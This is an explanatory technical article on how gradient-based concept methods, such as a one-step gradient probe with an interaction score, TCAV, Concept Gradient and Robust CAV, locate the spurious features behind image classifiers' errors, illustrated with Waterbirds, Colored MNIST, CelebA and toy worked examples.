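# Gradient-based methods for identifying the concepts that drive a classifier's errors

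## What it means for a concept to cause a classifier's error

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Its makers train it on pictures whose classes they know, then use it on new ones. Some of its mistakes are systematic because the network relies on something that accompanied the right answer in the training pictures but has no bearing on what the class means. Researchers have built many methods for detecting this kind of reliance inside a network. One family uses gradients, which also guide training, to work out which internal features would have to appear or vanish for a wrong answer to become right.

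Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into two classes, waterbird and landbird, and labels a gull in a bamboo forest "landbird" even though the gull's bill and feet are clearly visible. In the training pictures, nearly all waterbirds appeared in front of water and nearly all landbirds in front of trees, so a network could get most of those pictures right from the background alone. A natural guess is that the bamboo, or the lack of water, caused the error.

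This kind of failure has several names, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). Delzer and Bender's examples include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and one that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from markers specific to particular hospitals. Text classifiers have the same weakness. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out that when a network must decide whether two sentences contradict each other, words like "never" are a strong but unreliable clue to contradiction. Ordinary testing often misses the problem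 because the test data tend to contain the same correlation as the training data.

### Activations, loss and gradients

A network $f$ can be split at any layer into two parts, $f = h \circ g$. The first part, $g$, turns an input $x$ into an activation $a = g(x)$, a vector of typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The second part, $h$, turns the activation into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) splits the network just before its final layer, so $g$ does almost all of the processing and $h$ is only the final layer.

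The loss is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the true label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. If the network gives the gull a 0.1 probability of being a "waterbird", the loss is about 2.3; at 0.9, it would be about 0.1.

A gradient is a list of slopes. It holds one number for each quantity that could change, and that number is the rate at which the loss rises as the quantity increases slightly. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Training takes such steps in the network's weights $w$, the adjustable numbers inside $g$ and $h$:

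$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w L$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ a small step size. The change is lasting and affects every input that the network processes afterwards. A gradient probe leaves the weights alone and takes the step in the activation of one input:

$$a' = a - d \, \nabla_a L$$

where $d$ is again a step size. Nothing about the network changes. The analyst compares $a'$ with $a$ and then throws $a'$ away. For the gull, the comparison shows what the second part of the network would have needed from the first in order to score "waterbird" higher. The probe does need the true label, since there is no loss without one. The methods therefore work on an audit set, a collection of held-out inputs with class labels but without any labels for background or other suspected features.

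### Concepts as directions

People can't easily interpret a change in several hundred unnamed numbers, so the methods translate activations into concepts. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a notion that people can describe in ordinary language, such as "ear" or "fluffy". It need not be one of the classes. A single neuron rarely stands for a single concept, so researchers usually represent a concept as a direction in activation space. How far an activation extends along the "water" direction, called the concept coefficient, measures how much of that concept it contains. This approach assumes that networks encode concepts linearly. Most of the field builds on that assumption, though researchers dispute how generally it holds, as *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges.

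An analyst who already has a concept in mind can find its direction from labelled examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV. To get a CAV for stripes, the analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, computes their activations at a chosen layer, and fits a flat boundary that separates the two sets. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures of a concept. They also warned that the procedure always returns a vector, even for a randomly chosen set of pictures, so getting a CAV doesn't prove that the network encodes the concept.

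An analyst who does not know what to look for needs a method that proposes concepts. CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) presented in *CRAFT*, does this with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). It first collects the images that the network predicts as a given class, whatever their true label. Fel and colleagues stress this choice: their aim is to understand the model and not the labelling, and a collection of correctly classified images would leave out the failures. CRAFT then cuts the images into patches, resizes each patch and runs it through $g$. The $n$ resulting activations, each with $p$ numbers, form the rows of a matrix $A$. The last step is to find two smaller matrices whose product comes close to $A$:

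$$(U, W) = \underset{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}{\arg\min} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2$$

The double bars with the subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the formula minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. The $r$ columns of $W$ are the concept directions, and together they form the concept bank. Each row of $U$ contains one patch's $r$ concept coefficients. For a new image $x$, the bank stays fixed and the coefficients $u$ come from minimising $\lVert g(x) - uW^\top \rVert^2$ over all $u \ge 0$.

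Because no entry may be negative, the method builds every activation by adding concepts, never by cancelling one against another. The condition also pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, so a concept can be called active when its coefficient is above zero. The method applies only where the activations themselves are non-negative, as they are in any layer that ends with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative values with zero. The method does not name the concepts. A person looks at the patches with the highest coefficients and decides that one concept is "waves" and another "bamboo".

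Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also propose concepts without labels. An SAE is a small network that learns to encode an activation $a$ and then reconstruct it. Its encoder computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$ and its decoder returns $\hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the concept directions. The code $z$ is longer than the activation, but training limits it to a few nonzero entries. Zaigrajew and colleagues, for example, make the code 32 times as long as the activation and keep 64 entries nonzero. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) treats CRAFT and SAEs as dictionary learning under different constraints. In practice, SAEs scale better because they train with the same tools as any other network.

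Neither NMF nor an SAE recovers a uniquely correct set of concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them. This matters for spurious correlations because a bank built from whole pictures of waterbirds on water might contain one concept that mixes bird and sea. Cutting the pictures into patches should help, because a patch can show waves and no bird.

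### Why errors gather where a correlation breaks

A concept is intrinsic to a class if it is part of what makes an input a member, and spurious if it is correlated with the class in the training data without defining it. For waterbirds, webbed feet would be intrinsic and water spurious. The network does not contain this distinction, because both kinds of concept are directions that raise or lower a score. Only someone who knows what the class is supposed to mean can tell them apart. Vitry and colleagues define the terms for attributes, which are properties of the input. Experiments are needed to determine whether a direction in the network matches an attribute such as "has a water background".

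The gull comes from a dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built to study this problem. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the number of training pictures for each combination of bird and background:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that classifies by the background alone gets 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures right, or 95%. All 240 of its errors fall in the two small cells. On test pictures where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, the same rule would be right half the time, misclassifying every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Real networks also use the bird, so they do better, but they too make more errors when the background doesn't match the bird. One classifier examined in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) was 97.3%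 accurate on landbirds on land and 56.5% accurate on waterbirds on land.

The small cells have a large effect on training. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), ordinary training gave 74.9% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, but 33.4% without the 240 exceptions in the training set.

Errors also have a direction, which depends on the class under study. A false negative is a member of the class that the classifier assigns to another class, and a false positive is a non-member that it assigns to the class. The gull in the bamboo is a false negative for "waterbird" and, because there are only two classes, also a false positive for "landbird".

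If the network relies on water, then missed members of "waterbird" will tend to lack water and false alarms will tend to have it. Intrinsic concepts such as webbed feet should show the opposite pattern, because a missed member is still a waterbird and a false alarm is not. Vitry and colleagues base their interaction score on this contrast. It is only a tendency, since a gull whose feet and bill are hidden behind reeds can also be a missed member, and its activation lacks intrinsic evidence.

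### Three benchmarks and one measure

Three datasets recur in the experiments. For each, Vitry and colleagues use a training set in which the spurious feature agrees with the class in 95% of examples.

*Colored MNIST* adds colour to a well-known collection of handwritten digits. In one version, the task is to name the digit, from 0 to 9, and each digit has its own colour in 95% of the training pictures. Because the colour is artificial, an experimenter can recolour any picture and produce sets in which the correlation between digit and colour is different or absent. Several datasets share the name, so figures from different papers are often not comparable. The version in *ExMap*, for example, has only two classes, low and high digits, and a 99% correlation.

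The images in *Waterbirds* are birds cut out of one photograph collection and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues skewed only the training set. In their validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water backgrounds. Vitry and colleagues take their audit set from the validation data and describe it as having the same bias as the training set, which does not match the standard split. The difference matters because the balanced version contains far more of the informative errors.

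*CelebA* consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious feature. The correlation already exists in the standard training set, where 22,880 of the blond people are women and 1,387 are men, while people with other hair colours divide almost evenly. Vitry and colleagues discarded pictures to bring the correlation to 0.95. Gender is hard to target with methods that work on patches because, unlike a background, it has no single place in the picture.

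Average accuracy can hide errors caused by a spurious feature, so researchers report worst-group accuracy. They divide the test set into groups, one for each combination of class and spurious feature, and report the lowest accuracy among them. A standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 97.3%, weighted by how common each group was in training, but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Computing worst-group accuracy requires labels for the spurious feature, even when the method being evaluated finds concepts without them. The estimate can also be noisy when a group is small. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 50% in that group would have a standard error of almost four percentage points from sampling alone.

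Results on these datasets may not carry over to others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared rankings of methods for reducing reliance on spurious correlations and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on another benchmark, NICO++. In the paper's tests of whether a benchmark measures what it should, Waterbirds and CelebA did comparatively well, and Colored MNIST did less well. Success on Waterbirds is therefore real evidence about a method, but weak evidence about how it will perform on a very different problem.

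### Three claims about a concept and an error

"The bamboo caused the error" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different. A toy classifier with invented numbers makes this easier to see. Suppose it works with four concepts and computes the waterbird score minus the landbird score as

$$\text{feet} + 2 \cdot \text{water} - 2 \cdot \text{bamboo} + 0 \cdot \text{sky}$$

The photograph of the gull has coefficients of 2 for webbed feet, 0 for water, 1.5 for bamboo and 1 for sky. The total is −1, so the classifier predicts "landbird".

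The weakest claim is that a concept is *present in the errors*. Bamboo is active in this picture, but so is sky, which has no influence on the result. Counting active concepts over many errors would turn up both. Presence and use also come apart in real networks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which background and bird always matched. Worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could evidently recognise the birds all along, and the background had overridden what it recognised. (It had earlier training on a large general photograph collection, which probably helped.)

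A stronger claim is that *the output depends on the concept*, meaning that the scores would change if the concept's coefficient changed and the rest of the activation stayed the same. In the toy classifier, the output depends on feet, water and bamboo but not on sky. Setting bamboo to zero brings the total to +2 and corrects the prediction. Adding one unit of water or raising feet from 2 to 3.5 also corrects it. An error therefore seldom has only one cause, and dependence alone does not show that a concept is spurious. Gradients bear directly on this claim because they measure how the loss responds to small changes. Fel and colleagues caution that a gradient describes only small changes around an input and that gradients in large vision models are noisy. A concept can have a large gradient at one point but little effect when its coefficient changes by a larger amount.

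The claim of most practical interest is that *removing the concept removes errors*. Removal usually means deleting the part of the activation that lies along the concept direction. For a direction $v$ of length one, the new activation is $\bar a = a - (v^\top a)\,v$. In the toy classifier, this corrects the prediction for the gull. The output also depends on bamboo for a landbird in the same forest, with no webbed feet and a bamboo coefficient of 1.5. The classifier confidently and correctly labels that bird a landbird, with a total of −3, but removing bamboo raises the total to 0, a tie.

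Zaigrajew and colleagues use the term collateral damage for harm to inputs that never contained the concept, which can happen when the estimated direction overlaps with others. In their tests, even the linear method that separated concepts best caused some collateral damage. A removal experiment therefore has to report accuracy for every group, including those the classifier already handled well. It also needs a control that removes randomly chosen concepts, because removing any direction from an activation will change some predictions.

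## Scoring concepts by one gradient step on misclassified inputs

Before running a removal experiment, an analyst must choose which concept to remove. In May 2026, Vitry and colleagues published a method for choosing it. For each misclassified input in the audit set, they move the activation one gradient step towards the right answer and record which concepts switch on or off. They rank concepts highest when they switch consistently in the direction expected of a spurious concept. The analyst does not need the classifier's training data.

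### Building a concept bank for each class

For each class $y$, the procedure applies the CRAFT steps (patches, activations, NMF) to every audit input that the network predicts as $y$, correctly or not. This produces a concept bank $W_y$ of $r$ concept directions.

The patches are rectangular crops. An older method, ACE, cut pictures into segments and filled the area around each segment with a constant value, which Fel and colleagues say can introduce artefacts. Crops are less likely to cause this problem because many networks are trained on cropped pictures. In a convolutional network, CRAFT also averages the activation over all positions in the patch, so grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as the same concept.

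Solving for the concept directions and the coefficients together is hard, so Vitry and colleagues alternate between finding the best coefficients with the directions fixed and finding the best directions with the coefficients fixed. The reconstruction error never rises from one round to the next, and the process converges, though not necessarily to the best factorisation.

Choosing inputs by their predicted class affects how well the bank covers the errors. Patches from a landbird that the network mistakes for a waterbird go into the waterbird bank. The network classified the gull in the bamboo as a landbird, so the gull's patches go into the landbird bank, and the waterbird bank may have no direction for bamboo. When the method later decomposes the gull's activation with the waterbird bank, the part due to bamboo either stays unexplained or is attributed to the concept that resembles it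 most.

### Probing a single error

The next step is to collect the missed members and the false alarms of class $y$ from the audit set. With $\hat y(x)$ as the predicted class, these are:

$$\mathrm{FN}_y = \{(x_i, y_i) : y_i = y,\ \hat y(x_i) \ne y\}, \qquad \mathrm{FP}_y = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat y(x_i) = y,\ y_i \ne y\}$$

The procedure uses each misclassified input twice, as a false negative for its true class and as a false positive for the predicted class.

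For each error, the method computes the activation $a = g(x_i)$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and then takes the gradient probe:

$$a' = a - d \, \nabla_a L(h(a), y_i)$$

The label $y_i$ is always the true one, so the step moves the activation toward the class under study for a missed member and away from it for a false alarm. The step can make some entries of $a'$ negative, which is impossible for a real activation after a ReLU, so Vitry and colleagues make $a'$ non-negative before they continue. The simplest way is to clip it, replacing every negative entry with zero.

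The method then uses the same bank to compute the concept coefficients before the step, $u_y(a)$, and after it, $u_y(a')$. Each computation solves a non-negative least-squares problem, the same fit that CRAFT uses for a new image. The indicator $I_{y,k}(a)$ equals 1 if concept $k$ is active, meaning $u_{y,k}(a) > 0$, and 0 otherwise.

The toy classifier from the gull example shows these steps on a small scale. It computes the waterbird score minus the landbird score as feet + 2·water − 2·bamboo + 0·sky, and the gull's coefficients are 2, 0, 1.5 and 1, for a total of −1. Suppose that the activation is simply this list of four coefficients and that one bank contains all four concepts. A total of −1 corresponds to a "waterbird" probability of about 0.27, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −0.73 times (1, 2, −2, 0). With a step size of 2, the probe gives

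$$a' = (2,\ 0,\ 1.5,\ 1) + 1.46 \cdot (1,\ 2,\ -2,\ 0) = (3.46,\ 2.92,\ -1.42,\ 1)$$

and clipping changes the third entry to 0. The total is now about +9.3, firmly in favour of "waterbird". Water has switched on and bamboo has switched off. The coefficient for feet grew by more than 70%, but feet were active both before and after the step, so the switch records no change. Sky did not move at all because the output does not depend on it.

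### From switches to a score

Two estimators average these switches over the errors, one for missed members and one for false alarms:

$$E_{\mathrm{FN}}^{y,k} = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{FN}_y|} \sum_{\mathrm{FN}_y} \big( I_{y,k}(a_i') - I_{y,k}(a_i) \big), \qquad E_{\mathrm{FP}}^{y,k} = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{FP}_y|} \sum_{\mathrm{FP}_y} \big( I_{y,k}(a_i) - I_{y,k}(a_i') \big)$$

The order of subtraction differs. On missed members, a concept gains when the probe switches it on, and on false alarms it gains when the probe switches it off. The interaction score is the average of the two:

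$$S_{y,k} = \tfrac{1}{2} \left( E_{\mathrm{FN}}^{y,k} + E_{\mathrm{FP}}^{y,k} \right)$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A concept scores 1 only if every missed member lacked it and the probe always added it, and every false alarm contained it and the probe always removed it.

In the toy example, the gull adds +1 to water's score and −1 to bamboo's when the class under study is "waterbird". When the class is "landbird", the gull is a false alarm and the signs reverse. This is intended, because water is spurious support for one class and bamboo for the other. In a two-class task with one shared bank, each concept's score for one class would be exactly the negative of its score for the other, but this does not hold when the classes have separate banks.

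Each estimator divides by its own number of errors, so ten missed members have as much influence on $S$ as a hundred false alarms. The estimators also count net changes, so a middling score can result from a lot of inconsistent switching. If the probe switched a concept on in five of ten missed members and off in three others, the result would be 0.2, the same as if it switched the concept on in two and left it unchanged in the rest.

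### Ten missed waterbirds and ten false alarms

Suppose an audit set contains ten missed waterbirds and ten false alarms, which are landbirds that the network classified as waterbirds. The waterbird bank includes one concept for the shape of a waterbird and one for water. The shape concept is active in eight of the missed waterbirds, because most of them are clearly visible, and in three false alarms that happen to look like waterbirds. The water concept is active in two of the missed waterbirds and nine of the false alarms.

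Suppose also that the probe leaves both concepts active in every missed waterbird and inactive in every false alarm. The calculation is then:

| Concept | Active in missed members, before → after | $E_{\mathrm{FN}}$ | Active in false alarms, before → after | $E_{\mathrm{FP}}$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 8 → 10 | 0.2 | 3 → 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Water | 2 → 10 | 0.8 | 9 → 0 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

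Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as spurious when its score exceeds 0.55, so they would flag water but not shape. Twenty errors is a small sample, but the gap between the two scores is large compared with their standard errors, which would be about 0.10 for shape and 0.08 for water if each error were an independent draw.

The probe had the same effect on both concepts here, so the difference between 0.25 and 0.85 comes entirely from how often each was active beforehand.

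### The argument from asymmetry

The argument for reading a high score as a sign of a spurious concept starts with a partly biased classifier, which uses both intrinsic and spurious concepts. When the classifier misses a waterbird, the activation should still contain the intrinsic concepts. The spurious concept, water, is probably what's missing, so a correction will add it. When the classifier mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, there are no webbed feet to detect. Something else, most likely water, must have raised the waterbird score, and a correction will remove it.

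Vitry and colleagues illustrate this with coloured digits. In a training set where most 1s are red, the network may miss a cyan 1 and mistake a red 4 for a 1. The probe adds red to the cyan 1 and removes it from the red 4. It also pushes the cyan 1 towards the shape of a 1 and the red 4 away from it, because the gradient contains no information about which concept is spurious. But the cyan 1 already has the right shape and the red 4 never had it, so the switch for shape is small compared with the switch for colour.

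Counting which concepts are active in the errors would give the same contrast without a gradient. The paper considers activity alone too noisy, and uses the probe to pick out the concepts that a correction would add or remove. For example, sky might by coincidence be active in most false alarms and few missed members, but in the toy classifier the probe never adds or removes it, so its score stays at zero. The score is therefore meant as evidence that the output depends on a concept, not just that the errors contain it.

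The weak point is the premise that class members the network misses contain the intrinsic concepts, since a network can also miss a bird whose feet and bill are hidden. The argument only requires such cases to be less common than cases where the spurious support is missing. The paper predicts a weaker asymmetry for intrinsic concepts, not the absence of one, and an intrinsic concept that often went undetected could also score high.

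### Why the concepts must be non-negative

The argument treats each concept as present or absent, which makes sense only if amounts cannot be negative. Many other decompositions allow negative amounts. Principal component analysis, for instance, might describe backgrounds with a single axis that has water at one end and trees at the other. If the probe moved the gull from −1.5 to −0.5 on that axis, this could mean more water, fewer trees or both, and there would be no point at which water appeared. In a non-negative bank, the gull's lack of water is a coefficient of zero, and water can enter only if that coefficient becomes positive.

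The constraint also produces exact zeros, which the switch needs. Take two concept directions, (1, 1) and (0, 1), and an activation of (2, 1). Ordinary least squares reproduces the activation exactly with 2 units of the first concept and −1 of the second. If negative amounts aren't allowed, the best fit is 1.5 units of the first and exactly 0 of the second. *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (Slawski and Hein, 2012) shows that under suitable conditions this constraint can work about as well as the lasso, a standard method that explicitly penalizes the size of the coefficients.

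One of those conditions is that all the directions lie on the same side of some plane through the origin. Otherwise the constraint may have no effect. For example, if a bank contained both a direction and its exact opposite, a positive amount of one would equal a negative amount of the other. NMF directions always satisfy this condition because none of their entries is negative. The method therefore relies on non-negativity in the bank as well as in the coefficients.

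Even when some coefficients are exactly zero, the positive ones are not all meaningful. Slawski and Hein show that if the directions are perpendicular and the data are pure noise, each coefficient has a 50% chance of being positive. To identify the coefficients that are really nonzero, they propose discarding the small ones first. Vitry and colleagues count any coefficient above zero, so a trace of water in an activation counts as much as a large amount.

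The argument also omits that non-negativity applies to the concepts but not to the final layer. The claim that "evidence can only be added via positive concept activations" is true of the decomposition, but the weights in $h$ can be negative, so a concept that is present can count against a class. In the toy classifier, bamboo lowers the gull's waterbird score by 3 points, contributing at least as much to the error as the absence of water. A class member can therefore be missed even if it lacks none of the concepts that support the class. The method can still identify bamboo through the landbird bank, where the gull is a false alarm and the probe removes the support that bamboo provides.

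### Settings and cost

Vitry and colleagues take activations from the last ReLU layer before the final layer. They use these settings:

| Setting | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds and CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts per class, $r$ | 8 | 10 |
| Patch size, $s$ | 6 | 50 |
| Step size, $d$ | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Score threshold | 0.55 | 0.55 |

They chose the number of concepts and the patch size by checking how reliably a concept for the known spurious feature emerged. The background did not get its own direction when there were too few concepts. At least on Colored MNIST, adding concepts beyond a certain point stopped improving the results, and they suspect that NMF then spreads the colour over several directions. On Waterbirds, patches of about 50 pixels contained enough background to form a coherent concept but were still small compared with the image.

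The step size of 20,000 is very large. A step of 2 was enough to correct the toy classifier's error, and a step of 20,000 would take the gull's activation from (2, 0, 1.5, 1) to roughly (14,623, 29,242, 0, 1). The weights in a real final layer are usually much smaller than 1 or 2, but a step this long will still leave little trace of the original activation in most entries that the gradient affects. This matters for what the score measures. The value was chosen after trying a range of step sizes on Colored MNIST, where the score became more reliable as the step grew and then levelled off.

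When $h$ is only the final layer, the scores are a linear function of the activation, so the usual warning that gradients describe only small changes applies less here than at an earlier layer. In a two-class task, a longer step can never reduce the true class's advantage, even after clipping.

The threshold of 0.55 comes from Waterbirds. Above that score, the patches that most strongly activated a concept were on average more than 80% background. Raising the threshold would wrongly flag fewer concepts but miss more of the spurious ones. All these choices, including the step size, drew on datasets whose spurious feature was already known. An analyst with an unfamiliar classifier lacks that knowledge and would have to borrow the settings, just as the Waterbirds values were reused for CelebA.

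The method requires little computation. The concept bank is built once per class. Each error in that class then requires computing the gradient with one backward pass through only the final layer and solving two non-negative least-squares problems. Each solution gives the coefficients of all ten concepts, so the computation is not repeated for each concept.

Scoring concepts on Waterbirds would take roughly 860 least-squares solutions with ten unknowns each. The standard validation set has 1,199 pictures, according to the group counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on training classifiers to cope with shifts between groups. The classifier that Vitry and colleagues examined was 82.1% accurate on test pictures. At that accuracy, it would make about 215 errors on the validation set, each belonging to two classes.

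### What the method needs

The audit set must have correct class labels. The formal setting assumes that every label comes from an ideal classifier. A landbird labeled "waterbird" would look like a waterbird that the network missed, even if the network correctly classified it as a landbird, and the probe would push its activation towards the wrong class. Even a small share of wrong labels can account for a large share of the apparent errors. If a classifier disagrees with 5% of the labels and 1% of all labels are wrong, about a fifth of the apparent errors could be correct predictions.

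The analyst also needs access to the activations at a layer where they are non-negative, and to the part of the network after that layer. A service that returns only predicted classes is not enough. Someone must also name the concepts that the score ranks. To help with this, Vitry and colleagues run an image-labelling model called NOVIC on the 100 patches that most strongly activate each flagged concept.

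Errors are the scarcest data this method needs. If a class has no missed members or no false alarms, one of the two estimators is undefined, and if it has only a few, the score is unreliable. The number of errors depends heavily on how the audit set was assembled. The standard Waterbirds validation set contains 266 waterbirds, half of them on land, and the unmodified classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 45.9%. If that group was waterbirds on land, the rarest combination in training, the classifier would have missed about 72 of the 133.

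In an audit set with the same skew as the training data, only about 13 of the 266 waterbirds would be on land, and the classifier would misclassify about seven of those. For an estimate near 0.8, the standard error from these misclassified pictures alone would rise from about 0.05 to 0.15. Sagawa and colleagues note that validation sets are typically drawn at random from the available training data, and so would have this skew.

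The spurious feature must also appear in the audit set, although it need not be correlated with the class there. If no picture contains water, no patch can show it and the bank will have no direction for it. The audit set does not have to resemble the training data. The paper suggests using a validation split, inputs from deployment with newly checked labels, or stress tests that break suspected correlations. For a classifier that makes very few errors on ordinary data, it recommends stress tests or data from a different distribution. But a stress test requires some idea of which correlation to break, which is partly what the method is supposed to discover.

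## Other ways to score concepts with gradients

The gradient probe moves an activation in the direction that lowers the loss, then checks which concepts have changed. Most other gradient methods start with a concept's direction and calculate how the output would respond to movement along it. They differ in whether they describe a whole class or a single mistake. Some can attribute an error only to concepts in the input, such as the bamboo behind the gull, while others can also attribute it to a missing concept, such as water.

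The methods are easier to compare on the toy classifier, whose total is feet + 2·water − 2·bamboo + 0·sky. The gull's activation is again the list 2, 0, 1.5 and 1, which gives a total of −1.

### Slopes along a concept direction

The oldest of these methods is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. Kim and colleagues take a CAV $v_C$ of length one for a concept $C$ and compute how fast the score of class $k$ rises as the activation moves along it:

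$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v_C$$

Here $a$ is the activation of input $x$, and $h_k$ is the class's score before conversion to probabilities. A positive value means that slightly more of the concept would raise the score. The gradient is the same for every concept, so each further concept requires only one more dot product.

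To describe a whole class, TCAV uses the share of inputs for which this sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

The set $X_k$ contains every input with the label $k$, whether or not the classifier gets it right. A score of 0.9 for the concept water and the class "waterbird" would mean that slightly more water would raise the waterbird score in 90% of waterbird pictures. The formula ignores the size of the slopes, although Kim and colleagues note that an analyst could use a measure that includes it.

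TCAV therefore describes a class rather than the classifier's errors on it. An analyst could restrict $X_k$ to misclassified members, but the result would still differ from the interaction score because a slope doesn't measure how much of the concept is already present. In the toy classifier, the slope along water is 2 for both the gull in the bamboo and a gull floating on a lake.

The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. If $h$ is only the final layer, the slope is the same for every input, so the TCAV score for a given CAV can only be 0 or 1. In the toy classifier, water and feet would both score 1, and bamboo and sky would both score 0. The slopes vary between inputs only at earlier layers.

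Since even a random set of pictures produces a CAV, Kim and colleagues add a significance test. They learn the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures, and compute a TCAV score for each. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they would expect from a direction with no consistent effect.

An analyst can also replace the random pictures with examples of a second concept, which gives a relative CAV. Kim and colleagues suggest this for related concepts such as brown and black hair. For Waterbirds, a relative CAV could run from land backgrounds to water backgrounds. The slope along it would measure the effect of replacing land with water, which is closer to the suspected problem than adding water to a picture that still shows a forest.

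### Concepts that do not follow a straight line

A CAV represents a concept as a single direction that is the same for every input. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) instead represents the concept as a function $c(a)$, which can be any smooth function that predicts the amount of the concept from the activation $a$. Its gradient $\nabla c(a)$ is the direction in which the concept increases fastest at that activation, and it can change from one input to another.

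To build this function, Bai and colleagues copy the classifier and retrain the copy to predict concept labels. They first train only the last layer, then unfreeze earlier layers one at a time until predictions on held-out data stop improving. They use the same procedure to choose the layer at which to compute the gradients. They reason that this layer should hold enough information to predict the concept but as little else as possible, because otherwise the concept model and the classifier might rely on different information.

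For a single concept, the score is

$$\mathrm{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla c(a) \cdot \nabla h_k(a)}{\lVert \nabla c(a) \rVert^2}$$

The formula comes from the chain rule. If one number $a$ determined both the concept $c$ and the class score $y$, the effect of the concept on the score would be $dy/dc = (dy/da)/(dc/da)$. A real activation has many numbers, so infinitely many small changes to it would raise the concept by the same amount. For example, one change might alter only an object's colour, and another its colour and its shape. Bai and colleagues choose the smallest of these changes and measure how the class score responds.

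When the concept is a linear function of the layer's activations, Concept Gradient's value has the same sign as TCAV's sensitivity and differs only in scale. That difference can still change how concepts rank. In an example from the paper, the output is $0.1\,c_0 + c_1$, so $c_1$ has ten times the effect of $c_0$. A hidden layer stores $c_0$ at a hundredth of its size, and later layers enlarge it. At that layer, TCAV's sensitivities are 10 for $c_0$ and 1 for $c_1$, which reverses the order, while Concept Gradient gives the correct values of 0.1 and 1. Bai and colleagues think such extreme scaling is rare in well-trained networks.

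A more general version of the formula scores several concepts together and replaces the division with a pseudo-inverse, the nearest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. Suppose $y = x_0 + x_1$, with concepts $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1\,x_1$. The concepts get scores of 1 and about 1.09 when scored separately, but −9 and 10 when scored together. The joint score for $c_0$ is the change in $y$ when $c_0$ rises by one and $c_1$ stays fixed, which requires $x_1$ to fall by ten.

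Scoring concepts separately and scoring them jointly are both valid, but they measure different things. In a network trained on Waterbirds, the directions for water and for a waterbird's shape may overlap. Separate scores could then attribute some of the effect of shape to water. Joint scores would measure the effect of water with shape held constant, but could become very large if the two directions nearly coincided. Bai and colleagues score concepts separately in practice.

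### Taking a finite step

A slope describes an infinitesimal change, but correcting an error takes a finite one. To correct the gull, the total has to rise by more than 1. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, therefore move the activation a fixed distance $\alpha$ along the CAV and run the rest of the network on the result. Their method, Robust CAV, scores a concept by the change in the class's probability $p_k$:

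$$s_{C,k}(x) = p_k\!\left(a + \alpha \frac{v_C}{\lVert v_C \rVert}\right) - p_k(a)$$

This includes any curvature in the layers after the chosen one, which a slope leaves out. The method still assumes that the concept itself follows a straight line, so its strengths are the opposite of Concept Gradient's.

For the gull, a step of one unit along water raises the total from −1 to +1 and the waterbird probability from 0.27 to 0.73, so water scores 0.46. The same step along feet gives feet a score of 0.23. Pfau and colleagues use a step of 10 in all their experiments. In the toy classifier, a step of 10 along either concept would bring the probability close to 1, so water and feet would both score 0.73. A long step can therefore hide differences between concepts that all raise the probability, but whether 10 is a long step depends on the scale of the activations.

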